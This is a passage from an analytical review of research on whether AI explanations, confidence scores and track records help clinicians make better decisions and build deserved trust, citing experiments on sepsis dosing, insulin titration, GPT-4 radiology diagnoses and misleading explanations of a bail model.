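| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses and feature list | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the feature list didn't increase its influence. This may be partly because of how the software produced the list. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The list contained the features on which the patient was most typical of the group, so a doctor could learn from it why the system had chosen that group, but not why patients in the group should get that dose. Several doctors also commented that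 the listed features made little physiological sense.

Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the experiment measured influence on the doses doctors chose, not the quality of their decisions. If the list had moved doctors closer to the AI's dose, their patients might have been better or worse off.

The doctors also rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5, with averages of 2.2 among trainees and 2.0 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown how the list affected prescriptions.

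### Ratings of three types of explanation

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and anchors (short rules that are enough to keep a prediction the same). The model predicted whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five high-risk patients, 39 nurses and physicians saw all three types of explanation. They used a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement) to rate statements such as that the explanation had increased their trust in the model. They also ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

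| | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Self-reported influence | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Changes to the ranking, per explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attributions first, but the differences are small and only the last row measures behaviour. Even that measure is biased towards attributions, because an attribution explanation is already a ranking of features and is easy to copy into another ranking.

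The participants made no treatment decisions. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and a doctor on the research team had checked that they looked high risk, so there was no wrong prediction for an explanation to expose. The results show which format clinicians like, but not which one would help them. In medical imaging, the review by Ud Din and colleagues likewise links attributions more clearly to better opinions of the AI than to better decisions.

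Even a popular format can be useless if clinicians don't know the features. A European group is developing a model that uses whole-body scans to detect early cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can kill people with cancer. Interviewers showed 13 clinicians a mock list of SHAP values for an imaginary patient, with features such as torso fat, the pancreas and the iliopsoas, a hip muscle. Seven said they were familiar with all the features, but ten said they couldn't use them to judge whether the prediction was valid. The only two who said they could were specialists in nuclear medicine, who interpret such scans but don't treat the patients. One reason clinicians gave for wanting explanations was to pass them on to patients, but the doctors who treat those patients couldn't use this one.

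In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, by contrast, most of the cardiovascular staff found SHAP charts intuitive after a brief introduction. One clinician approved of a chart that ranked a well-known blood marker for heart failure highest: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The clinician was judging whether the explanation was plausible, but a model can give most weight to the right marker and still be wrong about the patient.

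### Insulin doses with real and faulty explanations

For insulin, researchers can at least compare a doctor's dose with one chosen by specialists. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with eight clinicians and 40 cases in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The clinicians chose doses without AI, then after seeing the AI's dose, and finally after seeing both the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between stages. The explanations used an extension of Shapley values that also gives credit to pairs of features.

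| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the AI's dose and explanation than without AI, but the explanation itself did not add a significant improvement. The clinicians all saw the same cases and went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Accuracy improved most among the less experienced clinicians and hardly changed among the others. Confidence rose in both groups.

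He and colleagues then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. For ten cases, they shuffled the features and their contributions into nonsense without telling the clinicians. The explanations became less helpful and in some cases harmful, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians did read the explanations and weren't just reassured by seeing one. However, the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less sure of the dose after reading a nonsensical explanation would lose points.

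The genuine explanations may not show how the model reached its recommendations, because the researchers turned specialists' objections to early versions into constraints on later ones. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose. After the researchers added a constraint, it counted as a reason for a higher dose, which makes medical sense. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the model that recommends the dose. If the model did treat the combination as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation was faithful to the model, and the correction hid a dangerous flaw.

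More detailed explanations don't reliably help either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer diagnoses, and neither trust nor accuracy consistently improved.

### GPT-4's reasoning and 101 radiologists

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a language model. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists in late 2025. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

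- a standard answer, with a diagnosis and little or no justification
- a differential diagnosis, with five possible conditions in order of likelihood and a short comment on each
- stated reasoning that led step by step to one diagnosis

| | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
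| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Stated reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Stated reasoning was the only format with a significant gain over no AI. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

Part of the gain must have a simpler cause, because GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it wrote out its reasoning. Radiologists followed right diagnoses about 90% of the time. When the diagnosis was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time, so they can't have been right in more than 70% of those cases. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with a right one would therefore raise their average accuracy by at least

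(90 − 70) ÷ 20 = 1 point

and by as much as 4.5 points if they would otherwise all have got that case wrong. Better advice could thus explain anything from a small part to more than half of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, stated reasoning still did better than the standard answer (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, stated reasoning had no significant effect. On those cases, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the standard answer, 94.0% with stated reasoning and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis.

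These percentages would fit eight of the 20 cases. GPT-4 was probably right in all or nearly all of them, since radiologists who received a wrong differential diagnosis usually followed it. The second check is therefore small and provides little evidence about catching errors. It does suggest that the differential diagnosis did badly overall because its first suggestion was wrong so often, rather than because the format confuses people when that suggestion is right.

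### Whether radiologists caught the errors

Reading stated reasoning did not lead radiologists to override wrong diagnoses more often than reading the standard answer, which had hardly any explanation. Radiologists who read the reasoning overrode about 70% of wrong diagnoses, while those with the standard answer overrode 69 to 75%, depending on whether the accompanying text was itself correct. Stated reasoning did much better than the differential diagnosis.

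The difference was in how often radiologists accepted correct diagnoses, particularly when GPT-4 had given bad reasons for them. Radiologists followed 94% of correct diagnoses that came with flawed reasoning and 81% of those that came with a flawed standard answer. Accepting a correct diagnosis is good for the patient, but a radiologist checking each step should have become more doubtful when a step was wrong. The radiologists may have recognised the correct diagnosis, or found the longer text more convincing.

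This evidence is limited too. GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with stated reasoning, so the 30% comes from 92 decisions. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so one group may have been more skilled than another by chance. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the standard answer was significant only at the 10% level.

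GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups. It dates from 2023, and much better models have replaced it. Newer models usually reason before they answer, so a hospital today could show only the answer and keep the accuracy that reasoning adds. It would then need to know whether showing the reasoning also helps, and this experiment can't cleanly separate that effect from the gain in accuracy.

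One published case shows why the differential diagnosis can mislead. A woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. In its stated reasoning, GPT-4 reached this diagnosis from the long-standing blindness, the mass and the pattern of spread, all of which a radiologist could compare with the case description. The differential diagnosis listed five conditions, but not melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other conditions.

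### Good explanations of wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. The AI gave no explanation for 20 of the images, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for the other 20. A text generator trained on radiologists' reports wrote the explanations to fit diagnoses the AI had already made.

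Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. They were rating medical accuracy, not faithfulness. An explanation can describe real features of an X-ray and attach them to the wrong diagnosis, which gives four combinations:

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate explanation | Convincing | Misleading |
| Less accurate explanation | Confusing | Revealing |

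Averaged over all the X-rays, no format was significantly better or worse than any other, or than no explanation. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people with only written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. In the "misleading" cases, a written explanation made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

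The participants liked written explanations best. Nearly four in five ranked them first or second of the four formats. On average, participants also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made the AI equally accurate in all four formats.

When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, as in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with text and a heatmap than with no explanation. But doctors can't select those cases in advance, because they would first have to know whether the advice was right.

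The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Neither found that text alone helped people reject wrong advice more than a plain answer did. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study at least did no worse with stated reasoning, perhaps because they were specialists or because GPT-4's long explanations gave them more details to compare with the case. Those details can help a doctor even if they leave out what drove the model's answer, as the reasons in the hiring tests did.

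### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations improve decisions in general, not just clinical ones, only as far as they let the person verify the answer. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which does not necessarily help the person check whether it is correct.

Suppose, for example, that an AI says a maze has a way out. To check this, a person would have to solve the maze herself, so she may as well ignore the AI or trust it blindly. If the AI also draws the route, she can see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall. Many mathematical puzzles are also hard to solve but easy to check. A bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one, though. And to show which of three exits is nearest, the AI would have to draw the shortest route to each.

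With answers that are easy to check, even a poor AI can help. Imagine a person who labels 80% of images correctly, and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, and otherwise relies on herself, her accuracy becomes

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

*In Search of Verifiability* lists 29 results from earlier experiments, most of them with feature attributions. In five, the explanation made the answer easy to verify, and in all five people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't make the answer easy to verify. People with the AI beat both benchmarks in only three of these, and in those three they also did so without explanations. However, the researchers who compiled the list also judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. None of the five successes involved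 a medical task.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it saves a lot of effort. In five experiments testing this, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was usually set to be right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

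Highlighting the route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which had 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference on small ones, presumably because people could easily solve those without help. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect on medium-sized mazes but found none. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use, such as a highlighted line instead of a written list of turns. It also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

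These experiments show that explanations can help people catch errors. But the simulated AI was unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a line through a wall. A model that misdiagnoses pneumonia may highlight a real shadow on the lung, leaving no comparable mistake in the image for a clinician to spot.

Some medical results fit this account. The boxes in the Johns Hopkins experiment showed physicians where to look for a rib fracture, which they could then check for themselves. The feature list for sepsis gave doctors no way to check the dose, and it had no measurable effect. The results for GPT-4's stated reasoning are harder to explain this way. Radiologists caught no more errors with it than with the standard answer, which suggests either that it didn't make checking easier or that easier checking mainly helps people confirm right answers.

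Many medical decisions can't be checked when they are made. Two patients with identical records may get the same treatment, and only one may recover. *In Search of Verifiability* therefore objects to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. It proposes that a person relies appropriately if she follows the AI when it is more likely than she is to be right, given what she knows at the time. A clinician choosing a sepsis dose would then judge the system by its record with similar patients, which a list of five features doesn't provide.

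### Arguing both sides and slowing people down

If people accept an AI's advice too readily, designers could withhold the recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* describes "evaluative" AI, which presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. This should keep a doctor from fixing on one answer too early, but similar formats have had discouraging results when tested.

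GPT-4's differential diagnosis came close to this format because it listed points for and against each condition. Radiologists still followed its first suggestion in most cases where it was wrong. This was an imperfect test of the format because GPT-4 also ranked the conditions and labelled one "Best Fit", which amounts to a recommendation.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, varied how much reasoning an AI left to the doctor. They gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex sepsis decisions, a kind of case the AI was known to handle poorly. Physicians chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time with plain recommendations but only 42.9% of the time with a less prescriptive type of advice, a significant difference.

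The physicians who saw plain recommendations weren't following them blindly, because that would have given them the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments. A definite proposal may be easier to challenge than a balanced set of considerations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a physical simulation of sepsis care, physicians likewise changed their prescriptions in only 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's recommendation.

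Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to slow people down, for example by making them wait before an explanation appears. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, in an earlier experiment this reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. People also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which would make such a system hard to introduce in a hospital.

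Thinking about an explanation also takes time. In the chest X-ray experiment, people spent 36 seconds on an image without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with text and a heatmap, although average accuracy was no better. The difference would add about 12 minutes a day for a doctor who reads 100 images.

Making doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's could protect them from its errors, but it may also remove much of the benefit. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions clearly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped if doctors saw them afterwards.

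## Whether explanations build trust that is deserved

Many clinicians want explanations before they trust an AI system. In a study of acute care staff, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents said that understanding how an AI generates its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. At least 32% therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second. An explanation could raise these people's trust in a system without giving them better reason to think it is accurate.

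### When trust is deserved

Trust is deserved if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls "warranted" trust. A user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished may never be disappointed, since a developer with a large budget may produce both a polished interface and a good model. But this trust isn't deserved, because it would stay the same if the developer put a worse model behind the same interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

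A single trust score can't separate deserved from undeserved trust, which is why the hospital would compare doctors' trust in a sound and a flawed version of its pneumonia classifier. With invented scores from 1 to 7, two explanation techniques might do this:

| | Sound version | Flawed version | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.35 | 0.3 |
| Technique A | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.35 | 0.3 |
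| Technique B | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.80 | 1.6 |

Technique A raises average trust by a full point, which would look like a success in a survey, but it also makes doctors trust the flawed version of the model more. Technique B lowers average trust, but the hospital should prefer it because distrust of a bad model is also deserved.

What people trust a model to do also matters. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls this a contract and recommends that researchers state it. In one of its examples, a model choosing between two options is right only half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation shows that it does better on some kinds of case than on others. A doctor who knows this can trust the model on the kinds of case it handles better, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. She still has no reason to trust it to treat men and women equally, which is a different contract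 and needs a different test.

Trust also requires risk. If nothing bad happens when the model is wrong, people's answers to "Do you trust it?" are weak evidence of trust. Experiments that use stored images, where no patient's care is at stake, all have this weakness to some degree.

### Four descriptions of one bad model

The clearest demonstration of undeserved trust is *How do I fool you?* by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019). They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant should and shouldn't count in a bail decision. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court topped the list to include. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

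In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations of the model. They then said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and court record, but not race or gender | 88% |

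The model was the same in every row, so differences in trust can't reflect differences in its quality. All three explanations gave the same answer as the model on 97 to 99% of test cases, so they would have passed a fidelity check, but an explanation can match a model's outputs without using the same features.

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the most misleading explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. Their percentages fit eight of nine students trusting it in one group and one of 11 in the other, so the ratio would have dropped to about five if one more student in the second group had trusted it. The difference between the groups is still far too large to put down to chance, even with so few students.

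The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, didn't prevent the effect. Similarly, participants in the biography experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues rated identical advice as fairer when the highlighted words were about jobs instead of gender.

Trust was about as low when the explanation mentioned race and gender as when students saw the model's actual rules, so explanations that show a model's flaw can produce deserved distrust. Another six students could explore several explanations, including how the model treated different races and genders, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish that exploring several explanations prevents undeserved trust. The experiment also didn't include a sound model, so it can't show whether any of the explanations would have helped students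 tell a good model from a bad one.

### Reviews of clinicians' trust

In most other studies, where researchers did not try to mislead participants, explanations usually raised trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of the effect on clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies and could either increase or decrease it in two. The other three found no effect or reached no conclusion.

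The five positive results are weak evidence. In one study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but nobody measured whether it had increased. Another study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions, one of those with mixed results, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept an AI's recommendations when explanations came with them, but the explanations didn't help them identify the incorrect ones. A possible reason, based on earlier interviews by the same team, is that some clinicians skipped the explanations and others looked in them for confirmation of what they already thought. None of the ten studies assessed what level of trust would have been right.

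In May 2026, Ud Din and colleagues reviewed a larger set, 51 studies in which people had evaluated explanations of medical images. For each outcome, they sorted the results of the studies that had measured it explicitly. The studies listed under "Resisting errors" in the table tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
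|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference for a technique | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Resisting errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations raised trust in 73% of the studies that measured it. A study counts as positive if trust went up, whether or not the AI deserved it. The studies in the last row come closest to testing whether the trust was deserved, but they make up only six of the 51.

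Six results are too few to estimate a success rate, and they need careful interpretation. One of the two negative results comes from the study of COVID-19 patients in Pavia, which did not compare outcomes with and without explanations. Both positive results come from unusual designs. In one, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the study with the mixed result, six clinicians became more confident in the AI's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong.

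The studies are also small. Two thirds had ten or fewer participants, and at least one had a single clinician. The table counts results, so it gives a study of one clinician the same weight as a study of a hundred. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias and 31 at high risk. (Their counts add up to 52 rather than 51, so one study must appear twice.) In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers only collected opinions of the explanations and didn't observe any diagnoses.

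Users' opinions can be a poor guide even to how well they understand an explanation. In one of the eight better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood what the AI showed them. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### How strong the case is for examples and concepts

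Most of the reviewed studies, 37 of 51, used feature attributions such as heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues tentatively rank two other families higher: explanations by example, which include counterfactuals and similar cases (11 studies), and explanations in terms of medical concepts (six studies). They think examples work better because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted region.

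Their strongest evidence for example-based explanations is an experiment in *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022). It randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation of a pneumonia classifier: LIME, relevance maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, or counterfactual X-rays. In the counterfactual X-rays, a generative network had made the lungs clearer or cloudier to change the classifier's answer. Participants looked at 12 X-rays and predicted the classifier's answer for each.

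The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's answers much better than either of the other groups, by about one and a half standard deviations. They were also more satisfied with their explanations and more often correctly described what the classifier responded to. Participants who had seen heatmaps tended to name parts of the body, such as the abdomen or the armpits, when the classifier was responding to how cloudy the lungs were.

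The results for trust are less clear. The counterfactual group trusted the classifier more than the relevance map group did (p = 0.03), but not significantly more than the LIME group, so the review overstates the result by calling counterfactuals superior on every measure. Mertes and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the comparison with LIME, but the test statistic printed beside it, −0.29, would correspond to a p-value of about 0.77. They also describe the two groups' trust as similar.

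People who saw LIME explanations trusted the classifier about as much as people who understood it far better. Mertes and colleagues suspect that the LIME group's trust wasn't justified, but they couldn't test this because everyone saw the same classifier. It was right on 91.7% of test images, but the researchers deliberately showed participants six X-rays it got right and six it got wrong. It isn't obvious how much trust the classifier deserved from someone who saw only those 12.

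This experiment also provides little evidence about clinicians. Its participants came from an online work platform, and only eight of them had any experience in health care. Yet the 118 participants make up about one in seven of the 861 people in a review of "clinician-centered" evaluations. Mertes and colleagues warn that experts might find the strongly altered X-rays exaggerated.

The most direct evidence on concept explanations comes from three studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists gave attributions low ratings for trust and usefulness. In another, attributions didn't help ten radiologists find more tumours. In the third, seven radiologists reported better understanding and trust with interactive explanations based on concepts, and scored the scans more accurately. The studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the reason for the better results.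 In a larger study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged concept explanations of fetal ultrasound useful about three quarters of the time. These ratings are also opinions, and don't show whether the clinicians trusted the right outputs.

### More detail without more trust

The breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians tested whether fuller explanations build more trust by adding detail in steps. The clinicians first diagnosed ultrasound images without the AI. They then saw the AI's diagnosis, next its probabilities for healthy tissue, a benign tumour and a malignant one, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally a version of the location that marked areas of high and low confidence. They diagnosed ten images at each step and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

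Ud Din and colleagues found that clinicians' trust didn't rise significantly as the AI's explanations became more detailed. The clinicians found the more detailed explanations harder to understand, and their diagnoses were less accurate than with the AI's answer alone. The levels of detail always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) report in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* that the size of the AI's confidence score did affect trust. High scores raised trust substantially, but they also led clinicians to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement and made clinicians take longer. The AI was right 81% of the time overall, and a clinician who treats a high score as a guarantee will accept some of its errors.

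### Confidence scores compared with explanations

A confidence score estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right, but doesn't show why the model gave it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people use such scores well. In their first experiment, 72 people judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and could then switch to the AI's answer. They gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half of them saw a statement that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people.

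Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often people switched to the AI's answer, which is strictly a measure of reliance. Without seeing the AI's confidence scores, people switched about equally often whether its confidence was near certainty or near chance. When the scores were shown, people switched more often if confidence was above 80%, and the effect of showing the scores varied strongly with the confidence level (p < 0.001). The same pattern held for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer.

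Better-placed trust didn't make people more accurate. The AI was right on 75% of the cases and the participants on 65%, and the participants were less accurate than the AI even when its confidence was low. If an AI is right on 55% of the hard cases and a person on 50%, knowing which cases are hard won't make the person more accurate unless they also know something the AI doesn't.

In the second experiment, nine people saw bars with each feature's Shapley value instead of a confidence score. They switched about as often as those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and no more often when the AI was confident than when it was unsure. The bars could in theory have revealed uncertainty, because the contributions may be small or cancel out when a model is unsure. Nine people are very few, and a better chart might have helped, but confidence scores had a clear effect in a comparison group of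 the same size.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed 139 people everyday photographs with the correct label and either a heatmap or the model's confidence scores for its top three answers. Participants had to judge whether the model had got the label right without seeing its answers. The gap in the table is the share of right outputs that people accepted minus the share of wrong ones they accepted.

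| Shown to participants | Accepted right outputs | Accepted wrong outputs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 75.2% | 35.6% | 39.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 57.9% | 20.5 |
| Relevance maps | 74.8% | 58.3% | 16.5 |
| SHAP | 33.5% | 21.9% | 11.6 |
| LIME | 59.0% | 50.0% | 9.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.1% | 49.6% | 6.5 |

People accepted right outputs most often with Grad-CAM, but they also accepted more than half of the wrong ones. SHAP heatmaps made people suspicious of nearly every output. A study that measured only trust would have ranked Grad-CAM first and SHAP last, although the two differed fairly little in the gap between how often people accepted right outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones. That gap was almost twice as large with confidence scores as with the best heatmap.

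The task was artificial, since a user normally sees the model's answer and doesn't know the correct one. No one judged the photographs without seeing an explanation, so part of each gap may come from people recognising which photographs were difficult. The heatmaps may not have contributed to the smallest gaps at all.

However, clinicians don't always trust an AI more when it is more confident. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust in an AI's diagnoses of skin lesions by 17.5%. Their average trust score was 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it wasn't, although the screen showed them which was which. Their trust varied much more with whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. The explanations may have drawn attention away from the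 confidence information, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

A score is also useful only if it is accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence matched how often it was right. A model that relies on a hospital tag can pass this check where it was trained and fail elsewhere. For example, the fever-and-tag formula would give a tagged patient with a fever a risk of 80% even at a hospital that tags every X-ray and where the true risk is much lower.

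Written explanations can also lead people to overrate an AI. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, people thought an AI that explained itself in text was better than an equally accurate one that used heatmaps.

### Track records

People also trust a doctor who has been right for many years, without following her reasoning. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls trust based on a track record extrinsic trust. A model's record is more directly connected to its quality than an explanation is, because the record gets worse if the model does.

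Some evidence suggests that a model's track record affects how much people trust it. Rezaeian and colleagues cite one experiment in which feedback on outcomes seemed to matter more than SHAP or LIME explanations, and another in which a model's accuracy influenced trust more than its confidence scores did. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that predicts which treatment a patient needs. The psychologists valued seeing the model's uncertainty and the factors for and against each prediction. However, they would trust it only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and wanted continuing data on how well it performed.

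In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians said they would come to trust an AI if it ran alongside their own judgement for a while. This kind of trial has two problems. If clinicians count agreement with themselves as success, as the melanoma clinicians seem to have done, they'll undervalue a model that is right when they are wrong. Each clinician also sees too few cases to judge accuracy reliably. A model that is right only 70% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting at least 17 of its first 20 cases right, which would look like 85% accuracy. Over 200 cases, its chance of reaching 85% is less than one in a million. A hospital that pools its cases and compares predictions with final diagnoses can therefore give staff a much better basis for trust than personal experience can.

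A record supports trust only in cases like those it covers. The classifier that relies on the tag would have an excellent record at the hospital where it was trained, but the doctors' trust in it would be misplaced as soon as the X-ray department changed its tags. An explanation might reveal this problem when the record doesn't. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* sets two conditions for deserved trust based on an explanation: the user must understand how the model really reaches its decisions, and that process must match what she already knows to be sound. A manager looking at a heatmap can rarely be sure that she meets the first condition.

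If the heatmap highlights the tag, the hospital can test whether the model relies on it by pasting the tag onto other X-rays. If it highlights only the lungs, the law students' experience with the bail model is a reason to stay cautious. The managers would do better to base their general trust in the model on results from several hospitals, and to show doctors a confidence score with each prediction after checking the scores on the hospital's own patients.

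## Whether one technique could serve all three goals

A hospital would save a lot of trouble if one explanation technique could help its engineer find the tag, help its doctors decide and give its managers a sound basis for trust. The argument that no technique can do all this has three premises:

- Techniques answer different questions about a model, and the answer to one question may be useless for another.
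- The people who read explanations differ in what they know and how much time they have.
- An explanation that reassures people whatever the model does can't also warn them when the model is flawed.

Researchers have proved part of the first premise for a family of feature attributions that includes SHAP, and have measured how often attributions conflict. Surveys, interviews and experiments support the second. It is plausible but not established that these differences call for different techniques and not just different displays of the same one. The third premise is true by definition, because people who see the same explanation for a sound and a flawed model have no reason to react differently. Measurement is needed to find out which techniques give the same explanation for both.

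The premises don't prove the conclusion, even together. A technique that highlighted the tag only when the model relied on it would give people reason to distrust the flawed model and trust the sound one, so finding bias and building deserved trust don't conflict in principle. The case against a general solution therefore depends on how the candidate techniques actually perform.

### What a feature attribution can't settle

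Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from a single blood marker. A patient has a value of 6, and the attribution compares this with a baseline of 0. With only one feature, Shapley values and integrated gradients both equal the model's output at 6 minus its output at 0. Here are four possible models, each of which follows straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | Risk at 0 | Risk at 4 | Risk at 6 | Risk at 8 | Attribution | If the marker rises from 6 |
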